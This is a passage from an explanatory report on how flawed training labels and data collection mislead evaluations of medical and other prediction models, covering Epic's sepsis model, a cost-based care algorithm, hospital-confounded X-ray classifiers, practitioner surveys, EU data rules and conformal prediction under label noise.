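According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before use. But with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to 183 septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment might have helped them, but there was one such patient for every 38 alerts.

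Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. They accepted diagnosis codes for some cases, but only together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the company had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

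Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing problem with 77,582 hospitalizations at the same centre. The AUC was 0.87 when they used all scores up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they used only scores from before the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Of the patients the model flagged before treatment, 5 percent developed sepsis, about the same as the 4.9 percent rate among all patients. In 85 percent of the septic cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria.

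Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because prediction is harder early in a stay, when the patient's record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the same two points, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is only a rough estimate of how much Epic's model relied on clinicians' actions, because the two models differ in other ways too.

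There is strong evidence that data-collection error in the labels and their timing made the original model look better than it was. There is weaker evidence about how good it would have been with better labels, since the basic model also did no better than chance before treatment. Much of the early uncertainty may be noise, given what hospitals record in the first hours. The Epic model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a 2023 study of nine hospitals that the University of Michigan describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. That pattern fits a distribution shift, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors.

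### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and its developers identified sepsis using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had retrained the model and put it into use. The retrained model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site.

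False alarms are still common. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of septic patients, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. This is partly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8 percent of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others. Among 10,000 encounters, catching 60 percent of the sepsis cases would mean about 108 correct alerts and 393 false ones. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

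The evaluation left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count result, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30 percent of all septic patients. Counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60 to 42 percent.

Two other evaluations ran the revised model silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same scores for 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group against three official definitions of sepsis. Between 2,366 and 5,832 encounters were septic, depending on the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston,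 using a version not retrained on local patients. It evaluated each patient's highest score and then the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

| Evaluation | Version | How the researchers judged the scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| | | Scores before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 |
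| | | Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, retrained locally | Medicare definition | 0.94 |
| | | Sepsis-3 definition | 0.89 |
| | | CDC definition | 0.85 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, not retrained | Highest score per patient | 0.86 |
| | | Scores hour by hour | 0.62 |

The choice of evaluation method can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Boston study, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one when the researchers counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method of taking each patient's highest score overstates a model's performance. It ignores false alerts long before onset in septic patients, and patients without sepsis often have short stays, which leave less time for a false alert.

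The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. In the Massachusetts study, 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the higher figure therefore comes from distinguishing seriously ill patients from those who went home. The 2021 study covered only admitted patients, so its AUC of 0.63 is not comparable with 0.89. The side-by-side test by Wong and colleagues is better evidence that the revised model is an improvement.

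The revised model also seems to depend less on what clinicians have done. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In Massachusetts, the AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when researchers used only scores from before the first antibiotics or blood culture. It did fall, to 0.75, for scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Because Epic changed the labels, the type of model and the training data together, nobody can say which change brought the improvement.

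The new labels still depend on clinicians. Hospital software counts a patient as septic under Sepsis-3 only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a case that clinicians missed goes into the data as "no sepsis". As with the billing codes, a test on the same kind of data would not reveal the error. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a more expensive alternative, in which a specialist unit confirmed every case in real time.

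In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the revised model, while more than 100 still used the original. *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, published by TechTarget, describes a meta-analysis of 22 evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, which found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those studies evaluated its first-generation models.

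### Costs in place of needs

Some American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the organizers use an algorithm to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied one such algorithm in a 2019 paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, and the organizers treated high costs as a sign of high need.

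The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Patients scoring in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, and those from the 55th up qualified if their doctor agreed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

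The cost forecasts were sound, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and they ranked lower on the list. Obermeyer and others calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

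The error here comes from the label, and survey statisticians would call it a validity error. The evidence for this source is stronger than for the sepsis model because the researchers trained new models on the same records and changed only the label, using either costs or the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up about 14 percent of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 27 percent in the illness model. The second figure may still be too low because people who rarely see a doctor have unrecorded illnesses.

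Neither more data of the same kind nor a measure of uncertainty would have revealed the problem. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding features can do harm. They trained two models to predict costs from data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had, and also selected more Black patients.

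Past spending helps predict future spending, but between two people with the same illnesses, the one who spent more is not necessarily sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models linear in the extra feature. Leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among cases alike in every other feature, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent noise, extra features generally help, which is the standard textbook result.

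A developer who tested both models against recorded costs would probably choose the larger one, which is worse at finding sick patients. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, because the released data are synthetic records made to resemble the originals without exposing any patient.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

Zech and others (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The AUC was 0.93 on held-back images from those two sources and 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

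About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A network could identify which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. X-rays contain many clues to their source, including the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. A rule that uses no medical information, and labels every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as clear, would catch about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the test data and wrongly flag about 20 percent of the other images, for an AUC of about 0.86.

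For an image drawn at random from the pooled data, the hospital is real evidence of pneumonia. The network learned this relation, which came from how the researchers had assembled the dataset. A random split put the same mixture of hospitals into the training and test data, so using the relation improved the network's test results. In Indiana, the clues to the hospital were useless. A relation carries over to a new setting only if the link between the image and its unrecorded context stays the same, and here that link had changed.

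The drop from 0.93 to 0.82 would be weak evidence by itself, because the Indiana set contained only a few dozen cases of pneumonia and the three sources had produced their labels in different ways. But Zech and others also selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, and the network then did about as well in Indiana as on held-back images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on held-back images rose clearly above the Indiana score. Because they set the difference in disease rates themselves, the experiment is good evidence that selection caused the gap.

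The same problem occurred on a larger scale in 2020, when researchers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. If each collection has its own style of lettering in the corner of every image, a model that relies only on the lettering will score perfectly on a test set drawn at random from those images, but no better than chance at a hospital that uses a single style.

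DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different collections. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-back images but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals, and the networks relied partly on text markers and the patient's position. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each image, which removed most of the lungs, and found that a network could still tell the collections apart. Some developers had used X-rays of small children as their negative images, so a model could succeed by telling adults from children. Roberts and others (2021) reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 models for chest images and found none of the models fit for clinical use.

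These were mostly research models, so the evidence shows how they perform on images from a new hospital but not how patients fare when doctors rely on them. Testing at another hospital would have exposed most of the failures. An even simpler check is whether a model can predict the label from the parts of the image that should not matter.

### How typical these failures are

Researchers are more likely to investigate a system if they suspect a problem, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a model that works as expected. Developers have the opposite incentive. The published cases therefore show that such errors can happen in widely used systems, but not how often they happen.

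A review of a whole class of models gives a better idea of the typical drop in performance. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues found that the AUC of intensive-care models averaged 0.037 lower on data from hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data. The drop was more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The original Epic model's shortfall at Michigan, 0.13 to 0.20, was several times the average. But the review covers only models that somebody chose to test elsewhere, such testing remains uncommon, and many of the studies used the same few datasets.

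Researchers can't identify the cause of a lower score at a new hospital from the score alone, because patients, instruments, coding habits and treatment all differ between hospitals. They have firmer evidence about causes for the care-management algorithm and the pneumonia network because they could train models themselves and change one thing at a time. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model whose training data they don't have.

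### Predictions that change the outcome

A model in use can also change the outcomes that researchers later judge it by. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 10 of those cases, only 10 alerts will be recorded as correct, and the model's measured precision will be 10% instead of 20% because the alerts led to effective treatment.

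Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose instead that doctors prevent none of the cases, but the alerts lead them to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 other patients whose organs are failing for a different reason. Under Sepsis-3, the software will count those patients as septic, and the files will show 30 correct alerts.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect may have inflated their results for the revised model. They found that the rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change after the switch, but this is only partly reassuring, because all four had already been using alerts from the old model and the comparison does not show what the rate would have been without alerts. Only the revised model's alerts reached staff during the study, so the second effect, if present, would also have favoured the revised model over the old one.

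At Michigan, the effect on the original model's measured accuracy was probably small. The 2021 study excluded hospitalizations in which the model could have sent alerts, while Kamran and colleagues kept them, and the AUCs before sepsis onset were nearly the same, at 0.63 and 0.62. The silent runs in Massachusetts avoided the problem because nobody saw the scores. But a silent run cannot show whether alerts help patients, because that also depends on how staff respond to them.

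Epic has cited evidence of such a benefit. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and others in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced alerts.

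Cull and others compared periods before and after the change, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die, the death rate is 20 percent. If alerts then lead staff to diagnose and code 30 milder cases they would have missed before, and all 30 patients survive, the rate falls to about 15 percent even though the alerts saved no lives. A trial that assigned alerts at random and counted deaths among all patients, coded as septic or not, would avoid this error.

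## Surveys of practice and the reasons for neglect

Researchers found the flaws in the sepsis and X-ray models because they looked for them. Interviews, questionnaires and reviews of published papers show more broadly how model builders treat their data. Many practitioners discover data problems late, and many papers omit information that readers need to judge the labels. None of these studies measured how many models use data that nobody checked.

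### What practitioners report

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. The researchers called a data problem that causes further trouble later in a project a "data cascade". They found that 92 percent of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 percent two or more in a given project.

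| Cause of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use differed from the training data | 54.7% | The weather moved a roadside camera, and the model failed to detect traffic violations |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | Patrollers disputed a model's forecasts of poaching sites, and the developers learned that most attacks were missing from the data |
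| Developers and data collectors had different incentives | 32.1% | Collectors left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Documentation was poor | 20.8% | A team lost four months of medical robotics data after collaborators changed its structure |

Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. For example, some developers trained models for eye disease on clean images, and the models then failed on images with specks of dust.

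The interviews are better evidence of how cascades arise than of how common they are, and the 92 percent figure is a poor guide to AI projects in general. The researchers recruited through developer communities, personal contacts and referrals, so there is no response rate. They asked specifically about data quality, and their definition of a cascade covers wasted effort as well as harm to patients. The definition also partly builds in late discovery, because a problem that a team fixes at once doesn't become a cascade.

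For *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), Wang, Irion and colleagues surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. In November 2024 they sent a questionnaire to contacts in more than 50 organizations, asked them to forward it, and posted it in online communities. Of the 250 people who started, 74 percent finished and passed the checks for careless or automated answers. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so this study has no response rate either. People who volunteer for an unpaid survey about data quality probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

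Even in this group, only half said they verified data for accuracy and reliability, while 66 percent filled in missing values. The most common unsolved problems were missing values (43 percent) and a lack of documentation (41 percent), followed by privacy (37 percent), incorrect values (33 percent) and bias (30 percent). Incorrect values are harder to spot than missing ones because they often look correct, so the figure for incorrect values covers only errors that someone noticed.

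### What papers say about their labels

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, read 164 papers on classifying data from Twitter, most of them preprints. In 74 of the papers, the researchers had obtained new labels from people. Of these, 24 percent gave no information about who the labellers were, 45 percent did not report how many there were, 47 percent did not mention any instructions, and 46 percent did not report whether more than one person had labelled the same item. Among the papers in which more than one person had labelled the same item, 70 percent reported how well the labellers agreed.

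*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more fields, using a random sample of 200 papers from about 26,000 published between 2013 and 2018 in the natural, medical and social sciences. Of the 200, 141 presented a new classifier, and 103 of those seemed to use labels based on human judgement, although 40 did not say so clearly. Only 45 papers included new labels, and 6 of those reported that several people had labelled the same items, compared with half of the papers with new labels in the Twitter review.

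Researchers may have taken a step, such as checking their labels, without reporting it, and readers cannot tell whether they did. The reviewers could also miss details that were reported. In the second study, their first answers all agreed only 48 percent of the time on average, usually because some reviewers had missed a passage that others had found. They settled the differences by discussion, so a detail would have gone uncounted only if everyone had missed it. The papers are also at least seven years old, and reporting may have improved since.

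### Survey weights that analysts leave out

Analysts of health surveys have information about how participants were selected but often don't use it. The American survey NHANES includes a larger share of older people and minorities than the population does, to produce reliable estimates for each group. It publishes a weight for each participant, roughly the number of people in the population that participant represents.

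In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on NHANES data to predict diabetes, one with survey weights and one without. Both had an AUC of 0.782 on unweighted test data. When they weighted the test data to represent the population, the AUC rose to 0.830 for the model trained with weights and 0.809 for the other. The confidence intervals for these two overlap, so the experiment does not establish that weighted training is better. But it shows that a model's score among survey participants can differ from its score in the population, which is usually the one that matters for health policy.

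Oh and colleagues also reviewed 16 methodological papers on learning from complex surveys. Ten dealt with weights or other design features when training a model and ten when evaluating it, but only three when splitting the data and two when deploying the model. The split matters because these surveys draw participants in clusters, such as counties. A random split puts people from the same county in both the training and test sets, so a model can score better on the test set by learning local patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

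The reviewers chose these papers for addressing survey design, so the review can't show how often other researchers ignore it. Oh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by West and others, which found that most secondary analyses of complex surveys left out design features. Omitting the weights can be harmless if selection depends only on variables in the model and the model is flexible enough. The reviewers therefore suggest running the analysis with and without weights and investigating any difference in the results.

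### Testing the explanations

One possible reason for the neglect is that most results in machine learning assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption excludes errors such as miscoded diagnoses and omitted groups, which helps explain why formulas for uncertainty contain no term for them. But much of statistics starts from the same assumption, and survey statisticians still developed the total survey error framework. The assumption explains gaps in theory better than it explains practice. Gruber and colleagues observe that, apart from active learning, the more theoretical work in both fields mostly ignores how better design and collection could reduce data uncertainty.

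Ready-made datasets may also help explain the neglect. In the 2021 review by Geiger and colleagues, 58 of the 103 papers with human labels relied entirely on existing labels. Interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that their courses had used clean practice datasets and had rarely taught them to collect or repair data. But 74 percent of the interviewees had gathered data from scratch for their projects, and they still had problems. For them, ready-made datasets can be at most an indirect cause, through the courses that used them.

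The evidence is strongest for the random split between training and test data. It puts the same systematic flaw in both sets, as with the hospital's billing codes, so the test score does not reveal the flaw. A 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang reported a model that could tell criminals from other people by their faces with very high accuracy. The photos of criminals were mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. Geiger and colleagues recount that Bergstrom and West argued the model had mostly learned to detect smiles. Testing on held-back photos from the same two sources would not have exposed this.

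The surveys of practitioners fit this explanation. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners had no clear measure of data quality and used a system's accuracy as a substitute. In the European survey, 68 percent said they dealt with data problems because of the possible effect on model performance. Someone with that motive will look for errors that lower the test score, but has little reason to look for those that leave it unchanged or raise it. Practitioners who use a random split can still recheck a sample of labels, but they lack the warning that might have persuaded them to spend money on it.

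Analysts also often work with data that someone else collected, and may not know what went wrong. The evidence that this causes neglect is mixed. In the Twitter papers with new labels, the most common labellers were the researchers themselves, in 22 of 74 cases. The health surveys are a better test, because the collectors publish the weights and document the design. Many analysts ignore both, so lack of information can't be the reason there. Oh and colleagues think the main barrier is that the methods are hard to implement. R has packages for complex surveys, while the popular Python libraries for machine learning often accept weights but have no built-in way to handle clusters.

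Finally, data work may earn too little credit. Interviewees said that papers about models led to jobs and prestige, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Data collectors had even less reason to take care. A community health worker in India told a start-up founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data were good. These accounts are plausible, but the study did not compare teams with different rewards.

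Professional norms may affect how much researchers report about their labels. In the Twitter review, papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics reported the most. Linguists have long had detailed annotation guidelines, and the Linguistic Data Consortium's instructions for labelling names and other entities in English run to 72 pages. However, the comparison involved few papers, and researchers who publish with the association may differ from others in other ways.

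### Are gains on benchmarks an illusion?

If data flaws are common and test scores do not reveal them, small improvements in those scores may mean little in practice. The statistician David Hand made this case in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006). He took ten datasets at random and compared the best published result he could find for each with linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from 1936. He measured both against a rule that always guesses the most common class. The simple method achieved between 85 and 100 percent of the best method's improvement over that rule. On the Pima dataset, for example, the guessing rule was wrong 35.0 percent of the time, the simple method 22.1 percent and the best method 19.8 percent.

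Hand argued that uncertainties left out of the comparison could easily outweigh a gain of two or three points. Customers change their behaviour, some labels are wrong, and a bank has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejected. The bank may also redefine "default" from three months of missed payments to four. Elaborate models fit finer details of the training data than simple ones, and Hand expected those details to be the first to change.

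He illustrated the point with loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a simple linear model and a more complicated decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to other customers in the order in which they had borrowed. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait that long to learn the outcomes it needed for training. By then it would have reached roughly the 40,000th customer, and the tree would already have been losing its advantage when the bank started to use it.

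Other statisticians and computer scientists replied in the same journal. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers often oversell new methods but pointed out that such methods can still be important progress. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave further evidence for simple rules but also pointed out that a small gain need not be meaningless just because analysts don't know how common each class will be or how serious each kind of mistake is, since they can compare classifiers without knowing either.

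In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances and questioned only whether they were as great in practice as people claimed. He also agreed that a classifier that reads zip codes was different, because the distributions in that problem probably change little.

Hand's argument is incomplete, because a flaw that is larger than a gain does not necessarily cancel it. Suppose two models have true error rates of 20 and 22 percent, and 5 percent of the test labels are wrong at random. The measured error rates will be 23 and 24.8 percent, so the better model still has the lower measured error. The gain disappears only if the flaw harms the better model more, as the changes in the bank's customers harmed the tree. The same happened later with the care-management algorithm, where the model with more features was worse at finding sick patients.

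Neural networks' gains on images and language since 2006 are far too large to dismiss in this way. The argument remains strongest for small differences between models that predict human behaviour from tables of records.

### Research that does deal with flawed data

Machine learning as a whole does not neglect data. There is extensive theory on label noise, missing values and distribution shift, and extensive work on tools that find anomalies in a dataset before training. Researchers in "data-centric" machine learning try to improve the data while keeping the model fixed. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which gives such work some of the credit it had lacked.

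Researchers have also proposed many ways to document data. Geiger and colleagues list seven proposals from 2018 and 2019, including "datasheets for datasets", "data statements", "nutrition labels" and a "bill of materials". A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, how they collected and labelled the cases, and what uses it suits. A developer would have learned from a datasheet for the hospital's files that the sepsis labels came from billing codes, although a datasheet does not correct errors. Practice seems to lag behind the proposals, since 41 percent of the European practitioners still named poor documentation as a problem in 2024.

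Gruber and colleagues direct the charge of neglect at research on uncertainty quantification, where it fits better because work on label noise and documentation rarely affects the uncertainty estimate attached to a prediction. Even this narrower charge is based on a reading of the literature, not a count of papers about uncertainty that consider how the data were produced.

### What statistical offices and EU law ask for

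Statistical offices have formal standards for these errors. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, they should measure and document both sampling errors and other errors, such as those from nonresponse or mistaken answers. The code is self-regulatory, but EU law requires member states to report on the quality of the statistics they send to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

In 2022, methodologists from several national offices published a framework for machine learning, the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms. It has five dimensions: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. None of these is specifically about the training data. The 2024 paper on algorithmic fairness in official statistics proposed adding fairness as a dimension and addressing data explicitly.

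The EU's AI Act applies to companies and public bodies as well. Article 10 sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement. Providers must have procedures covering the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and suitability for the purpose. They must also look for biases and take steps to prevent them. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

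The article sets no maximum error rate. The duty to assess whether data suit their purpose may matter more, because a provider that took it seriously would have to ask whether billing codes adequately record who had sepsis.

The Act entered into force in 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages. According to Wang and colleagues, providers were due to comply with Article 10 from August 2026 unless the EU postponed the date through a proposed amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

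The General Data Protection Regulation has applied to data about identifiable people since May 2018, whatever the level of risk. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people the right to have mistakes in their data corrected. It also limits collection to what is necessary, which can conflict with the aim of a complete dataset. For example, a provider may need to know patients' ethnicity to check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups, but the regulation treats ethnicity as especially sensitive. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

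## What stated uncertainty warrants, and how people use it

A doctor who uses a prediction model usually gets one number for each patient, but the right response depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a model trained on a hospital's records predicts a 30 percent risk of sepsis for each of three patients there, Anna, Ben and Clara.

| Patient | Similar past patients | Recorded cases of sepsis | Source of the uncertainty | Fitting response |
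|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4,000 | 1,200 | Patients like her have different outcomes | Accept the 30 percent and decide on treatment |
| Ben | 10 | 3 | The hospital has seen too few patients like him | Gather more cases, order another test or defer to a specialist |
| Clara | 4,000 | 1,200 | Coders missed one case in four, so her true risk is 40 percent | Check the charts behind the labels |

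The standard error of Anna's estimate is 0.7 percentage points, so more files would hardly change the estimate. Ben's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 percent. Clara's estimate is 10 percentage points too low, although its standard error is as small as Anna's.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone forced to decide. If missing a case is ten times as bad as treating a patient without sepsis, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 9 percent, which includes all three patients. If the treatment had serious side effects and the doctor gave it only above 35 percent, Anna would go untreated, as she should, but so would Clara, who needs treatment. Ben would also go untreated if the doctor had to decide now, but another test could easily move his estimate past 35 percent, so the test may be worth waiting for. *Rethinking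 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes more generally that the best decision given someone's beliefs can still be a poor one if those beliefs do not match reality.

All three patients have the same prediction of 30 percent and the same entropy of 0.88 bits, so neither number distinguishes them. Disagreement within an ensemble might single out Ben, although estimates of model uncertainty based on disagreement are often too low. It would not single out Clara, because every model in the ensemble was trained on the same codes. The doctor has to know how the hospital produced its labels to tell her case from Anna's.

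### A guarantee about recorded labels

Some methods come with a formal guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right label in, say, 90 percent of cases. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, describe the procedure, which works with any trained model:

1. Set aside some cases with known labels, for example 99, that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
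2. Give each one a score that is high if the model assigned a low probability to its recorded label. A common choice is 1 minus that probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration cases, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible label and keep those that do not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.75, the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 25 percent. A patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent gets a set containing only "no sepsis". Anna, Ben and Clara each get a set with both labels, so the doctor learns only that the method rules out neither outcome. Jiménez and colleagues point out that conformal prediction does not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty and was not designed to.

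The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore within the threshold. A poor model still reaches 90 percent coverage, but its sets are larger and less informative.

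The 90 percent is an average over all patients. If 80 percent of the patients are adults, coverage could be 94 percent for adults and 74 percent for children. If the hospital later opens a children's ward and children become 60 percent of its patients, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and overall coverage falls to 82 percent.

The guarantee also applies only to labels produced in the same way as those in the calibration data. Suppose 5 percent of the recorded labels are wrong. The sets contain the recorded label in 90 percent of cases. In the worst case, that 90 percent includes every wrongly labelled case, and the sets for those cases all omit the true label, so the guarantee for true labels is only 85 percent.

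Missed diagnoses can produce this worst case. If 15 percent of patients have sepsis and the coders miss a third of them, 5 percent of the labels are wrong and the recorded rate is 10 percent. A method that returned the set "no sepsis" for everyone would cover 90 percent of the recorded labels but only 85 percent of the true ones.

By the same reasoning, an analyst who wants to guarantee 90 percent coverage of true labels has to aim for 95 percent coverage of recorded ones. Einbinder and colleagues discuss a correction for errors of known size but doubt it is very useful, because the size is hard to estimate.

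They also argue that prediction sets usually contain the true label more often when the calibration labels are noisy. The model tends to give a wrong label a low probability, so the label gets a high score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. In one experiment, they calibrated an image classifier on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5 percent of the images. The sets contained the majority's label about 93 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when they calibrated on the majority's labels.

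In simulations with ten classes and 5 percent wrong labels, coverage rose to about 94 percent when the errors were spread evenly over the classes. It fell below the target when examples of the rarest class were mislabeled as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that such errors are not unusual in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormality as normal. The reassurance in their title therefore applies better to random mistakes than to errors in the hospital's billing codes. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also proves that label errors can push coverage in either direction.

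Analysts who know the error rates of their labels can find the right threshold from noisy labels alone, using the method in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025). The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it would not suit labels from coders who miss sepsis mainly in patients with a low temperature.

Correcting the labels also makes the prediction sets more informative. In an image experiment, *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reports that automatic cleaning reduced the share of wrong calibration labels from 4.6 percent to under 0.9 percent, and that the sets became smaller at every calibration size tested.

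### Calibration when the cases change

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given a 30 percent risk of sepsis, 30 percent develop it. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If a model gave every patient the hospital's overall sepsis rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat.

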